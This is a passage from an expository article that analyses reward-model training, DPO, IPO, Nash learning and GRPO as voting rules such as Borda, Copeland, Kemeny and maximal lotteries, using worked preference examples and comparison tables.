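A developer could still notice the difference by checking how well the model fits. The average KL divergence between the true and predicted votes is 0.11 for the first group and 0.002 for the second. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) call this kind of misfit the agreement cost, because it remains even when the model can score every answer separately. In their example, three answers form a cycle in which each beats the next by two votes to one. To match all three votes, each score would have to exceed the next by $\log 2$, which is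 impossible because the differences around a loop must add up to zero. The best fit gives all three answers the same score.

The theorem establishes only that the two sets of scores rank the answers in the same order. Their spacing may differ, and the spacing of the fitted scores affects how strongly later tuning favours the top answer.

### Five assumptions

The theorem concerns one prompt at a time, whereas a real reward model shares its parameters across prompts.

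It also assumes that the developers know the population's preferences for every pair. In practice they have a few labels for a few pairs, and the scores follow the Borda order of those labels.

The Borda result requires that each answer's score can be set independently, but real reward models compute scores from features that answers share. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) points out that a reward function linear in fixed features cannot in general implement Borda's rule, and can even violate unanimity, which Borda's rule guarantees.

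The fourth assumption is that both answers in every pair come from the same distribution $D$. If developers match some answers mostly against weak rivals and others mostly against strong ones, the slope condition still equates actual and predicted wins, but the function $f$ is no longer the same for every answer, so the last step of the proof fails. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) note in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that an early demonstration that the loss can go against consistent majorities relied on comparing some pairs more often than others.

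Even when this assumption holds, the result depends on $D$. In the first group of five, red's Borda score exceeds blue's by $0.5\,D(\text{green})-0.1$, so red comes first only if green makes up more than a fifth of the sampled answers. If green makes up a tenth and red and blue share the rest equally, blue scores 0.555 and red 0.505. Since the answers usually come from the developers' own model, a new version that produces fewer green answers could change the winner even if nobody's preferences change.

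Finally, the loss needs a finite minimiser. If everyone prefers one answer to all the others, raising its score always reduces the loss, so the score grows without limit. Glickman, in *Introductory note to 1928*, gives a condition that rules this out: however we divide the competitors into two groups, someone in the second group has beaten someone in the first. The colours example meets this condition because some people prefer red to green, some green to blue and some blue to red.

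Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) avoid the problem in *Distributional Preference Learning* by adding a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_y r(y)^2$, which makes the minimiser finite and unique. When all pairs are equally common, the proof still works, except that the Borda score now equals $f(r^\star(y))$ plus a positive multiple of $r^\star(y)$. This sum also increases with $r^\star(y)$.

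### From chess tournaments to annotators

The mathematics dates from the late 1920s, when the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo wanted to estimate the strength of chess players in tournaments where some had played more games, or harder opponents, than others. He gave each player a strength $u$ and assumed that player $a$ beats player $b$ with probability $u_a/(u_a+u_b)$. Setting $r=\log u$ gives the Bradley–Terry model.

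Zermelo also proved that if every player meets every other equally often, and a finite solution exists, the fitted strengths rank the players by their number of wins. This is the Borda result with games in place of votes. He designed the method for uneven schedules, where counting wins is unfair, and tried it on the New York chess tournament of 1924.

Few people noticed Zermelo's paper. David and Edwards (2001), in *The Evaluation of Tournament Outcomes*, write that statisticians learned of it only in the mid-1960s, although Glickman found one citation from 1955. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the same model in 1952, apparently without knowing of Zermelo's, and Lester Ford proved the ranking result again in 1957. In 1963 Hans Bühlmann and Peter Huber showed that, among models in which the chance of winning depends only on a difference in scores, the logistic model is the only one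 whose best fit always ranks players by total wins.

The connection to voting came later. Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues (2009), in *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking*, stated the theorem in a form that Halpern and colleagues regard as closest to the modern one. Siththaranjan and colleagues then applied it to RLHF to study hidden context, which is anything that affects an annotator's choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity. The model is fitted only to $P(y\succ z)$, averaged over all annotators, and the theorem describes how it ranks answers as a result.

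One of their examples is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. This saves most users a little time but could cause a few to lose their place at college.

The hidden context can also be the instruction an annotator was given. Anthropic's public preference data combine comparisons by annotators who were looking for helpful answers with comparisons by others who were looking for harmless ones. A reward model trained without the annotators' instructions as an input adds up votes on the two criteria as if they came from two groups of voters.

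Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that annotators can gain by misreporting their preferences, as voters can under Borda's rule. Two of the three people who like blue best could pretend to prefer green to red, ranking their real second choice last. The totals would then be 6 for blue, 5 for red and 4 for green, and blue would win.

### Majority labels and Copeland's rule

Developers often clean up the labels before fitting the reward model. If several annotators judge the same pair, the developers may keep only the majority's choice and treat the dissenting votes as noise. Discarding those votes changes the voting rule. Halpern and colleagues list several prominent projects that have done this.

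After this step each answer wins or loses each pair outright, so its total is the number of rivals it beats. The fitted scores still rank the answers by these totals, which is now Copeland's rule. In the colour example, blue comes first because it beats two rivals, while red beats one and green beats none. Xiao and colleagues prove the general result and call the method Copeland RLHF.

Blue now wins all its comparisons, so no finite scores minimize the plain loss. Adding Siththaranjan and colleagues' penalty, with $\lambda=0.1$, to the sum of the losses on the three pairs gives scores of about 1.76 for blue, 0 for red and −1.76 for green. A smaller penalty spreads the scores further apart but doesn't change their order.

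Xiao and colleagues show that if everyone ranks all the answers, this method always puts a Condorcet winner first and respects unanimity. A Condorcet winner comes first because it beats every rival, which no other answer can do. If everyone prefers $x$ to $y$, then anyone who prefers $y$ to some third answer also prefers $x$ to it, so $x$ beats everything that $y$ beats, and it beats $y$ as well.

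The drawback is that the size of a majority no longer matters. Red's unanimous victory over green counts as much as blue's three-to-two victory over red. A tie gives neither answer a win, so the simple version of the argument needs an odd number of voters or a rule for ties.

Small panels make the effect weaker than the theorem suggests. Suppose a reward model pools many similar prompts, and a fresh panel votes on the colours for each one. The panels are drawn from a large population with the same mix of preferences as our five people. In panels of three, a majority prefers blue to red about 65 per cent of the time. Blue needs more than two thirds to overtake red in the pooled totals, so red still comes first. In panels of five, a majority prefers blue 68 per cent of the time, and blue wins. Whether a project follows Borda or Copeland can therefore depend on how many annotators it assigns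 to each comparison.

### When each pair has one evaluator

Xiao and colleagues ask why RLHF has worked well in practice even though Borda's rule can fail to choose a Condorcet winner. They look for an explanation in how companies collect labels. OpenAI has described showing an annotator between 4 and 9 answers to a prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs. Having a second annotator judge every pair would double the cost, so Xiao and colleagues assume that exactly one annotator judges each pair.

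They prove that the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss then puts a Condorcet winner first if there is one. If the majorities are all consistent with a single ranking, the loss recovers that ranking. This is compatible with the Borda theorem because, with one label per pair, every recorded vote is 1 to 0. Borda's rule, which adds up points, then gives the same ranking as Copeland's rule, which counts victories.

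But a Condorcet winner among the labels may not be one among the people. Suppose everyone prefers red to green, 60 per cent prefer blue to red, and 60 per cent prefer blue to green. Blue is then the population's Condorcet winner. If a different randomly chosen person judges each pair, the labels make blue the Condorcet winner only 36 per cent of the time. They make red the winner 40 per cent of the time and form a cycle the other 24 per cent.

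If one person judges all three pairs instead, the fitted order is her own ranking, which makes the procedure a random dictatorship for that prompt. Blue comes first with probability 0.6 and red with probability 0.4.

The guarantee also weakens once a reward model generalises. Suppose a thousand prompts ask for a favourite colour in slightly different words, each with its own evaluator, and the model gives red the same score every time. The model is then fitting the pooled votes of a thousand people, and red overtakes blue again. The single-evaluator theorem would apply fully only if the model learned nothing from one prompt about another, but reward models are meant to generalise across prompts.

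So the theorem does little to explain why RLHF works. Xiao and colleagues call the consistency "largely incidental", a by-product of limited budgets. They also show that unanimity can fail in this setting. An evaluator who prefers $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$ and $z$ to $x$ produces three equal scores, even though every recorded vote between $x$ and $y$ favours $x$.

### Choosing a loss to match a rule

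The results so far start from a loss and work out which voting rule it follows. In Differential Voting, An and colleagues instead start from a voting rule and design a smooth loss to match it. They do this for Copeland's rule and Kemeny's rule, which picks the ranking that disagrees with the fewest individual votes. For our five people, Kemeny's rule ranks blue first, then red, then green. That ranking disagrees with four votes, while red, blue, green disagrees with five.

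Let $\Delta$ be the score of the first answer minus the score of the second, and let $v$ be $+1$ if the annotator prefers the first and $-1$ otherwise. The two losses are

$$\ell_{\text{Kemeny}}=\sigma\!\left(-\frac{v\Delta}{\tau}\right),\qquad \ell_{\text{Copeland}}=-v\tanh\!\Big[\beta\big(\sigma(\Delta/\tau)-\tfrac12\big)\Big]+\frac{\lambda}{2}\Delta^2.$$

As the smoothing parameter $\tau$ shrinks, the first loss, Soft Kemeny, approaches 1 when the scores disagree with the vote and 0 when they agree, so its average becomes the share of votes that the ranking contradicts. An and colleagues prove that in this limit the best scores rank the full set of answers in a Kemeny ranking, or the closest to one that the model can represent.

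Their result for the second loss, Soft Copeland, is weaker. They show that for any single pair, the best score difference favours the majority's choice. They also point out that the ordinary logistic loss has the same property. That loss still follows Borda's rule once several pairs have to share one set of scores. They add that a smoothed count of victories approaches Copeland's count, but it counts victories under the fitted scores, which may not match the voters' majorities.

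The hard limit of Soft Copeland leads back to Kemeny's rule. As $\beta$ grows, the hyperbolic tangent approaches $+1$ or $-1$. If the $\lambda$ term is negligible, the average loss is then twice the share of contradicted votes, minus one, so minimizing it is equivalent to minimizing Kemeny's objective. Copeland's and Kemeny's rules can give different results when preferences form a cycle. Suppose A beats B by 70 to 30, B beats C by 65 to 35 and C beats A by 60 to 40. Each option has one victory, so Copeland's rule gives a three-way tie, while Kemeny's rule and the hard limit of Soft Copeland both rank A, B, C. Copeland's and Kemeny's rules give the same top answer whenever a Condorcet winner exists.

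An and colleagues summarise in a table which axioms each loss satisfies. Independence there means that the order of two options doesn't depend on how people rank a third.

| Loss | Voting rule | Majority's favourite wins | Unanimity | Independence | Condorcet winner wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, exponential, hinge | Borda-like | No | Yes | No | No |
| Soft Copeland | Copeland | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
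| Soft Kemeny | Kemeny | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Two entries need correcting or qualifying. An option that most people rank first beats every rival head to head, so any rule that always elects the Condorcet winner also elects the majority's favourite. The "no" for Soft Kemeny in the third column therefore contradicts the "yes" in the last. The error probably arose because the table uses one label for two different axioms. Pairwise majority consistency requires a rule to reproduce the majority ranking only when all the pairwise majorities fit into a single ranking, so it doesn't apply if there is a cycle among the losing options. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) gives an example with four options where a reward function meets this requirement but doesn't put the Condorcet winner first.

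A "Borda-like" loss can still rank answers differently from Borda. The hinge loss, $\max(0,1-v\Delta)$, stops penalising a pair once the preferred answer leads by one point. Minimising it for our five people gives red and blue equal scores, one point above green, although red's Borda total is 7 and blue's is 6. Bühlmann and Huber's theorem gives a reason to expect such differences from losses other than the logistic.

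An and colleagues tested their losses on artificial votes over five, seven or nine options, with one free score per option and no language model. The logistic loss often missed the Condorcet winner when they mixed groups with different preferences. Soft Kemeny always found it, and Soft Copeland usually did, except when the contests were close.

They also report that the logistic loss stayed far from the Kemeny ranking even when the artificial preferences came from a single consistent scale of quality. This is surprising because, if the chance of preferring one option to another rises with the difference in quality, Borda's rule and Kemeny's rule both rank the options by quality, and the ideal logistic fit should too. Some of the measured gap may therefore come from sampling noise or incomplete optimisation rather than the voting rule.

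The new losses may also make models harder to train. When a model is badly wrong about a pair, the logistic loss still has a nearly constant slope, so training keeps moving the scores towards the right order. Soft Kemeny's slope approaches zero for confident mistakes as well as for confident successes, so a model that starts out badly wrong about a pair may stay wrong.

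## Fine-tuned models as voting rules: RLHF, DPO, IPO, Nash learning and GRPO

In the second half of RLHF, developers tune the language model on the reward model's scores, which can make an answer with a slightly higher score far more probable than the others. For the five people and three colours, the fitted scores were 1.55 for red, 1.24 for blue and 0 for green. With a common penalty setting and a reference model that gives the colours equal probability, the tuned model answers "red" about 95 per cent of the time, although three of the five people like blue best. Other tuning methods favour blue on the same votes.

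### From scores to probabilities

Fix one prompt, and let $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ be the reference model's probability of answer $y$. The developers look for the distribution $\pi$ that maximises

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. The solution multiplies each reference probability by the exponential of reward divided by penalty:

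$$\pi^\star(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')\,e^{r(y')/\beta}.$$

To see why, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives $r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^\star(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+\beta\log Z$. Substituting this into the objective leaves

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^\star).$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the second is zero only at $\pi=\pi^\star$. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) uses this rewriting to prove that the optimum is unique. The formula is much older than language models, and physicists know it as the Gibbs distribution. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces its use in control theory to work by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007, work that language model researchers largely rediscovered.

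Tuning multiplies the odds of answer $y$ over answer $z$ by $e^{(r(y)-r(z))/\beta}$. Red's reward is about 0.305 higher than blue's, so the odds of red over blue grow by a factor of 1.36 at $\beta=1$ and by a factor of 21 at $\beta=0.1$. If the reference model gives each colour a probability of one third, tuning at $\beta=0.1$ gives red 95.5 per cent, blue 4.5 per cent and green about two chances in ten million.

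The reference model still affects which answer ends up most probable. Halpern and colleagues point out that Borda scores determine the order of the ratios $\pi^\star(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, so the answer with the highest Borda score has the largest ratio but may not be the most probable after tuning. If the reference model had given blue 30 times red's probability, blue would still be ahead after tuning, by about 1.4 to 1. The people who wrote the pretraining text therefore keep some influence over the result alongside the annotators.

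### A logarithmic pool, if rewards were averaged

Suppose the developers could read each annotator's own reward $r_i(y)$ and average these rewards with weights $w_i$ that sum to one. If annotator $i$ alone had set the reward, tuning would produce $\pi_i(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r_i(y)/\beta}$, which we can call her ideal model. Tuning on the average reward gives

$$\pi^\star(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\sum_i w_i r_i(y)/\beta}\;=\;\prod_i\Big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r_i(y)/\beta}\Big)^{w_i}\;\propto\;\prod_i\pi_i(y)^{w_i},$$

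which is the logarithmic pool of the annotators' ideal models. If two annotators have equal weight and their ideal models say yes with probabilities 0.8 and 0.1, the tuned model says yes with probability 0.40. Pretraining on text by two such people would give 0.45, because it minimises the KL divergence in the opposite order.

*KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) gives an identity that solves the case where developers penalise departures from several reference models at once. The optimum is the logarithmic pool of those models, tilted by the reward.

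Ordinary RLHF doesn't average rewards, however. It fits one reward function to the annotators' choices, and the choices pass through the logistic function before the fit combines them. Suppose three annotators compare two answers. Two of them favour the first by 2 units of reward and the third favours the second by 6. The average reward favours the second answer by 0.67. If each annotator chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model, the first answer wins a share

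$$\frac{\sigma(2)+\sigma(2)+\sigma(-6)}{3}\approx 0.588$$

of the votes, so the fitted reward favours the *first* answer by 0.36. At $\beta=0.1$ and with an even reference, tuning on the average reward would favour the second answer by almost 800 to 1, while tuning on the fitted reward favours the first by 35 to 1. The third annotator's strong feeling counts for little because the logistic function is nearly flat at $-6$. Halpern and colleagues show that the problem is general: unless the function linking rewards to choices is linear, populations with different average rewards can produce identical votes.

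*What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) describes RLHF as a different logarithmic pool. Its two members are the reference model, with weight 1, and the distribution $e^{r(y)}/\sum_{y'}e^{r(y')}$, with weight $1/\beta$. This reading holds for any reward function, but the pool doesn't preserve unanimity because the weights don't sum to one. At $\beta=0.1$ they sum to 11, and if both members give "yes" a probability of 0.6, the pool gives it about 0.99.

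### DPO and IPO as voting rules

DPO skips the reward model by using the formula for the optimum in reverse. Since $r(y)$ equals $\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$ plus a constant, and the constant cancels in comparisons, the developers can put this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss and fit $\pi$ directly. The optimum is the Reference-Tilted Bradley–Terry rule of Holliday and colleagues:

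$$\pi(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,u_y^{1/\beta}}{\sum_z\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)\,u_z^{1/\beta}},$$

where $u_y=e^{r^\star(y)}$ is the answer's fitted Bradley–Terry strength. The rule's output is also the idealised optimum of RLHF when the developers fit the reward model to the same votes, so DPO too gives red 95.5 per cent.

Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) replaces the logistic loss with a squared one. Write $h(y)=\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$ for the amount by which tuning has raised an answer's log-probability. When every pair is equally common, the version of IPO that learns from a fixed set of comparisons, called offline IPO, has the same minimiser as

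$$\sum_{y\neq z}\Big(h(y)-h(z)-\tfrac{1}{\beta}P(y\succ z)\Big)^2 .$$

Each pair appears twice, once in each order, and together the two terms pull the gap $h(y)-h(z)$ towards $\frac{1}{\beta}\big(P(y\succ z)-\tfrac12\big)$. No single set of values can usually match every pair, and the least-squares compromise averages each answer's targets over all its opponents. When everyone ranks all the answers, this gives

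$$\pi(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\mathrm{Borda}(y)/\beta}.$$

Holliday and colleagues call this proportional Borda. DPO matches Borda's rule only in how it orders the answers, whereas IPO's optimum depends on the Borda scores themselves. If comparing an answer with itself counts as a tie, red's score is 0.63 and blue's is 0.57, so at $\beta=0.1$ IPO gives red 65 per cent, blue 33 per cent and green 2 per cent. For people who rank only some of the answers, Holliday and colleagues propose Borda-IPO, a variant that computes Borda scores in one pass over the data and uses them as targets.

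DPO and IPO differ most when people agree. If everyone prefers one of two answers, the Bradley–Terry gap has no finite optimum, so DPO keeps pushing the other answer's probability towards zero however large the penalty is. IPO has a finite target, which at $\beta=0.1$ is the reference odds multiplied by $e^5$, or about 148.

### Nash learning and maximal lotteries

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) doesn't give each answer a fixed score. Its developers instead train a model of $P(y\succ z)$ for pairs of answers and treat tuning as a game. Two players each choose a distribution over answers, an annotator compares one answer drawn from each, and each player tries to win as often as possible while paying a penalty for departing from the reference model. Neither player can do better at the equilibrium by changing strategy alone. Both play the same distribution there, and it satisfies

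$$\pi(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{P(y\succ\pi)/\beta},$$

where $P(y\succ\pi)$ is the share of people who prefer $y$ to an answer drawn from $\pi$ itself.

This is IPO's formula, except that each answer is compared with one drawn from the tuned model instead of one drawn uniformly from the whole list. For the five people, the reference model gives green a third, but tuning makes green rare, and once its share drops below a fifth, blue has the advantage over red. At $\beta=0.1$ Nash learning gives blue 64 per cent, red 31 per cent and green 5 per cent. At $\beta=0.01$ blue gets more than 99.9 per cent.

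As the penalty shrinks, the equilibrium approaches a maximal lottery, a rule that Germain Kreweras proposed in the 1960s and Peter Fishburn developed in 1984. Let $M(y,z)=P(y\succ z)-P(z\succ y)$ be the majority margin. A distribution $p$ is a maximal lottery if

$$\sum_{y,z}p(y)\,q(z)\,M(y,z)\ge 0\quad\text{for every distribution } q .$$

Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that Nash learning without a penalty produces maximal lotteries, provided people choose at random when they are indifferent between two answers. A Condorcet winner, such as blue, receives all the probability. Removing green from the list changes the result under RLHF but not under this method.

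If the majorities form a cycle, the lottery divides the probability among several answers. In the earlier example, A beats B by 70 to 30, B beats C by 65 to 35 and C beats A by 60 to 40. The maximal lottery gives A 33 per cent, B 22 per cent and C 44 per cent, and every answer then has an expected margin of zero against the lottery. For three answers in a cycle, each one's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. C gets the most because A beats B by the widest margin, even though Kemeny's rule ranks C last.

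### How common are cycles?

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, without ties or a penalty, Nash learning settles on one answer exactly when there is a Condorcet winner. Otherwise it mixes at least three answers. A cycle is not enough to cause mixing, because three answers can beat one another in a circle while a fourth beats all three.

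To estimate how often this happens, they suppose that each annotator draws a ranking at random. Every answer has a positive weight. The annotator picks her first choice with probability proportional to the weights, her second choice from the rest in the same way, and so on. With at least three annotators and $n$ answers, the chance of at least one majority cycle is at least

$$1-c_1e^{-c_2n}$$

for some positive constants $c_1$ and $c_2$. Up to logarithmic factors, the chance of a Condorcet winner falls like $n^{-1/2}$ with three annotators and like $n^{-2/3}$ with five, and the rate approaches $1/n$ as the panel grows.

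The number of answers, not annotators, makes cycles nearly certain here. With a fixed list of unequally weighted answers, adding annotators makes cycles rarer. The share of annotators who prefer $y$ to $z$ approaches $\lambda_y/(\lambda_y+\lambda_z)$, where $\lambda$ is an answer's weight, so the majorities eventually rank the answers by weight.

The theorem also requires the weights to stay within fixed bounds as the list grows, so any one answer's chance of being ranked first falls towards zero. This is plausible for a prompt with thousands of acceptable replies, such as a request for a poem, but not for an arithmetic question, where annotators will keep ranking the one right answer first however many wrong ones the model generates.

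Liu and colleagues conclude that, with high probability, reward models cannot represent human preferences, because a single score per answer can match all the majorities only if they contain no cycle. RLHF can fail even without a cycle, as in the colour example, where it still favours red.

### How GRPO combines rewards with the reference model

DeepSeek used Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO) to train its reasoning model R1-Zero. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of answers and scores them. An answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average score, divided by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and penalises departures from the reference model.

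Vojnovic and Yun work out where this process can come to rest, leaving aside a cap on the size of each update. Let $A(y)$ be the advantage that $y$ can expect in a group with answers drawn from the tuned model. Advantages average to zero within a group, so their condition for any answer that keeps some probability simplifies to

$$\pi(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{1-A(y)/\beta}.$$

GRPO doesn't compute a logarithmic pool, because its penalty removes the exponential from the formula. The penalty is meant to estimate $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, and its average value does so when answers are sampled from the current model. But training follows the penalty's gradient, which matches that of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$. This second divergence grows without limit as the tuned model's probability of giving an answer that the reference model would give approaches zero, so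 the probability of losing answers falls much more slowly than it would under RLHF's penalty.

Suppose two answers are equally likely under the reference model, one always scores higher, and $\beta=0.04$, which Vojnovic and Yun report as the default in Hugging Face's training library. With groups of two, the worse answer still has a probability of 2 per cent after training. With the same advantages and the intended penalty, the odds against the worse answer would be 72 billion to one.

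Dividing by the standard deviation also removes information about how much better one answer is than another. In a group of two, the better answer gets an advantage of $+1$ and the worse one $-1$, whether their scores differ by 0.001 or by 10. The size of the gap also cancels out in very large groups when a question has only two possible answers. If developers subtracted the average without dividing by the standard deviation, and corrected the penalty, the optimum would again take RLHF's form.

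With groups of two, GRPO's reward term is the same as Nash learning's, apart from constants. What GRPO aggregates then depends on where the scores come from. Red wins every comparison if the fitted reward model scores the colours, but blue comes out ahead if a randomly chosen person judges each pair. The table gives the optimum for each method when the reference model is uniform and the penalty is 0.1.

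| Method | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF and DPO | 95.5% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Offline IPO | 64.6% | 33.1% | 2.3% |
| Nash learning | 30.6% | 64.3% | 5.1% |
| GRPO in pairs, scored by the reward model | 93.6% | 3.3% | 3.1% |
| GRPO in pairs, judged by a random person | 19.6% | 72.9% | 7.5% |
| Maximal lottery (no penalty) | 0% | 100% | 0% |

A penalty of 0.1 isn't comparable across all rows, because DPO's scores are log-odds while IPO and Nash learning use vote shares. This difference in scale explains part of the gap between 95.5 and 64.6 per cent, but it doesn't alone explain why some methods favour red and others blue.

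### When extra support lowers an answer's probability

Monotonicity, one of the least controversial axioms in voting theory, requires that an answer's probability not fall when a voter moves it up in her ranking and nothing else changes. Holliday and colleagues prove that DPO and proportional Borda satisfy it at every penalty strength. Maximal lotteries violate it, as Fishburn already knew, and so does Nash learning if the penalty is weak.

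The cycle of A, B and C shows how this can happen. Suppose 5 of the 100 voters, who rank C first, B second and A last, move A above B. A now beats B by 75 to 25, and the other two majorities are unchanged. The maximal lottery gives A a probability of 30 per cent instead of 33, while C rises from 44 to 50. A's larger victory weakens B, and because B is the only answer that beats C, this helps C, which beats A.

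A strong enough penalty prevents such reversals. Holliday and colleagues prove that Nash learning is monotonic over all possible profiles if and only if $\beta\ge 3/8$. The threshold drops to $1/8$ if every voter submits a consistent ranking, with or without ties. They note that the original Nash learning team tried penalties from 0.005 to 0.02 and reported results at 0.008, far below either threshold.

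Raising the penalty to $1/8$ would secure the guarantee, but the model would respond rather weakly to feedback. With two answers and a reference model that gives them equal probability, a 60 to 40 majority would move the odds only to 2.2 to 1, compared with about 270,000 to 1 at a penalty of 0.008.

The related axiom of positive involvement requires that adding a voter who ranks an answer first never lowers that answer's probability, and negative involvement requires that adding a voter who ranks it last never raises it. Proportional Borda satisfies both, since the new voter gives her favourite more points than any other answer. DPO and Nash learning fail both at every penalty strength.

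DPO's failure is more surprising, given its connection with Borda's rule. Suppose nine voters rank A, B, C and one ranks C, B, A. The reference model gives C a probability of 90 per cent, and A and B 5 per cent each. At $\beta=1$ the tuned model gives A 53 per cent. Adding a voter who ranks A first, then C, then B lowers A's probability to 50 per cent.

Unexpected votes change Bradley–Terry scores more than expected ones. Nearly everyone already preferred A to C, so the newcomer's vote for A over C changes the scores little. But nine in ten preferred B to C, so her vote for C over B raises C's score a great deal. Although A is her favourite, her ballot reduces A's lead over C from 3.27 to 3.06. Under Borda's rule, it would have increased that lead by a point.

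Holliday and colleagues find much larger effects using human rankings that OpenAI collected and reference probabilities from real models. In one case, adding a single voter who ranks an answer *last* raises its probability under DPO from 7 per cent to more than 99 per cent. In their most dramatic examples, the reference models put almost all their probability on one answer. When the reference gave every answer equal probability, they found only negligible violations by DPO. Their experiments also examine how often such cases arise in real data.

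Maura-Rivero and colleagues count participation among the virtues of maximal lotteries. This is compatible with the failure of involvement, because participation concerns whether a voter likes the whole lottery better for having voted, and she can prefer it even if her favourite loses some probability. They also favour maximal lotteries because no other rule satisfies versions of Arrow's conditions when lotteries are allowed. Holliday and colleagues reply that the axioms behind a well-known characterisation of maximal lotteries are not clearly more compelling than monotonicity. They don't recommend abandoning Nash learning, however. Proportional Borda is the only method with no failures in their results, and it can still pass over a Condorcet winner.

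### Whether the order of training matters

Developers often tune a model in stages, using the output of one stage as the reference model for the next. An update rule is commutative if two batches of feedback give the same final model in either order. DPO is commutative because each batch multiplies an answer's probability by a factor that depends only on the votes in that batch, and multiplication gives the same product in any order. Holliday and colleagues compare this to Bayesian updating, with each batch as a piece of evidence.

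Training in stages can distort the result even though the order of the stages doesn't matter. If the developers run DPO on the five people's votes at $\beta=0.1$, then run it again with the result as the reference model on the votes of five more people with the same preferences, the odds of red against blue become $21^2$, or more than 400 to 1. Training once on all ten people would leave them at 21 to 1.

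Nash learning isn't commutative at any penalty strength, because each answer's tilt depends on the tuned model and therefore on the reference model it started from. Holliday and colleagues split one set of OpenAI's rankings into two groups and applied the rule with $\beta=0.01$. Updating on the first group and then the second gave one answer almost all the probability, while reversing the order gave almost all of it to a different answer. A company that uses Nash learning in stages may therefore settle a disagreement between two groups of annotators by choosing which group to train on first.

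### Giving each group its share

RLHF and Nash learning can both leave a large minority unrepresented. If 51 per cent of people prefer the first of two answers and 49 per cent prefer the second, both methods give the first answer a probability that approaches 1 as the penalty approaches zero. A shift of two percentage points would reverse the result. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, propose that an answer's probability should instead reflect the share of people who rank it first.

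Random dictatorship does this exactly, but pairwise votes don't contain enough information to compute it. Suppose half of one population ranks red, green, blue and the other half blue, green, red. In a second population, half rank green, red, blue and the other half blue, red, green. Every pair is tied in both populations, but nobody likes green best in the first, while half do in the second.

Pairwise votes do provide an upper limit. If $y$ is someone's first choice, she must prefer it in every comparison, so the share of people who rank $y$ first can be no larger than its worst result against any rival, $u_y=\min_{z\neq y}P(y\succ z)$. Kim and colleagues give each answer a probability proportional to this limit:

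$$\pi(y)=\frac{u_y}{\sum_z u_z}.$$

For the five people, the limits are 0.4 for red, 0.6 for blue and 0 for green, which match the true shares. In the second group from the previous section, three people rank red first, one blue and one green. The limits are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and the rule gives red 50 per cent, blue 33 per cent and green 17 per cent. Blue gets more than the 20 per cent of people who rank it first because pairwise votes don't show whether an option is many people's first choice or their second.

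Kim and colleagues prove that the rule is monotonic and respects unanimity. It also limits manipulation, since a group with a share $w$ of the population can't raise its favourite's probability above $(1+w)/2$ by misreporting its preferences, and the limit is usually tighter.

The proportional rule can't always elect a Condorcet winner, and neither can any other rule that guarantees every group a positive fraction of its share. Blue is the Condorcet winner among the five people, but electing it outright would give no probability to red, which the other two prefer. Kim and colleagues offer a compromise that multiplies each $u_y$ by $e^{\kappa u_y}$ before rescaling. At $\kappa=0$ this is the proportional rule, and as $\kappa$ grows it concentrates on the answer whose worst result is best, which is the Condorcet winner if there is one.

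They tested the trade-off on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. RLHF's choice won 78 per cent of comparisons against a randomly drawn film and Nash learning's won 77 per cent, but both methods gave some groups' favourites no probability. The proportional rule's choice won only 60 per cent, but every group's favourite received at least 49 per cent of its proportional share. Proportionality was much harder to achieve when they fine-tuned a small language model on questions about favourite colours, with ten colours and a thousand simulated evaluators. The worst-served group's favourite got about 9 per cent of its proportional share under the proportional rule and practically nothing under DPO.

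## Near-duplicate answers and unanimous preferences: where the rule fails

Some failures of reward models, such as those caused by paraphrases, come from Borda's rule itself and would remain even if developers had unlimited data and gave every answer its own score. Others arise only because a real reward model computes all its scores from shared parameters. These failures can reverse a preference that every annotator holds, which Borda's rule never does.

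### Paraphrases as extra candidates

Suppose ten people compare three suggestions for the weekend. Four of them rank museum, hike, film; three rank film, museum, hike; and three rank hike, film, museum. The museum gets the most votes across all pairwise comparisons, so a reward model with a separate score for each answer puts it first. The language model then generates a second film suggestion in slightly different words. Everyone ranks the two film suggestions as equal, so the votes between them split five to five.

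| Answer | Votes with one film answer | Votes with two |
|---|---|---|
| Museum | 11 | 15 |
| Hike | 10 | 17 |
| Film (each) | 9 | 14 |

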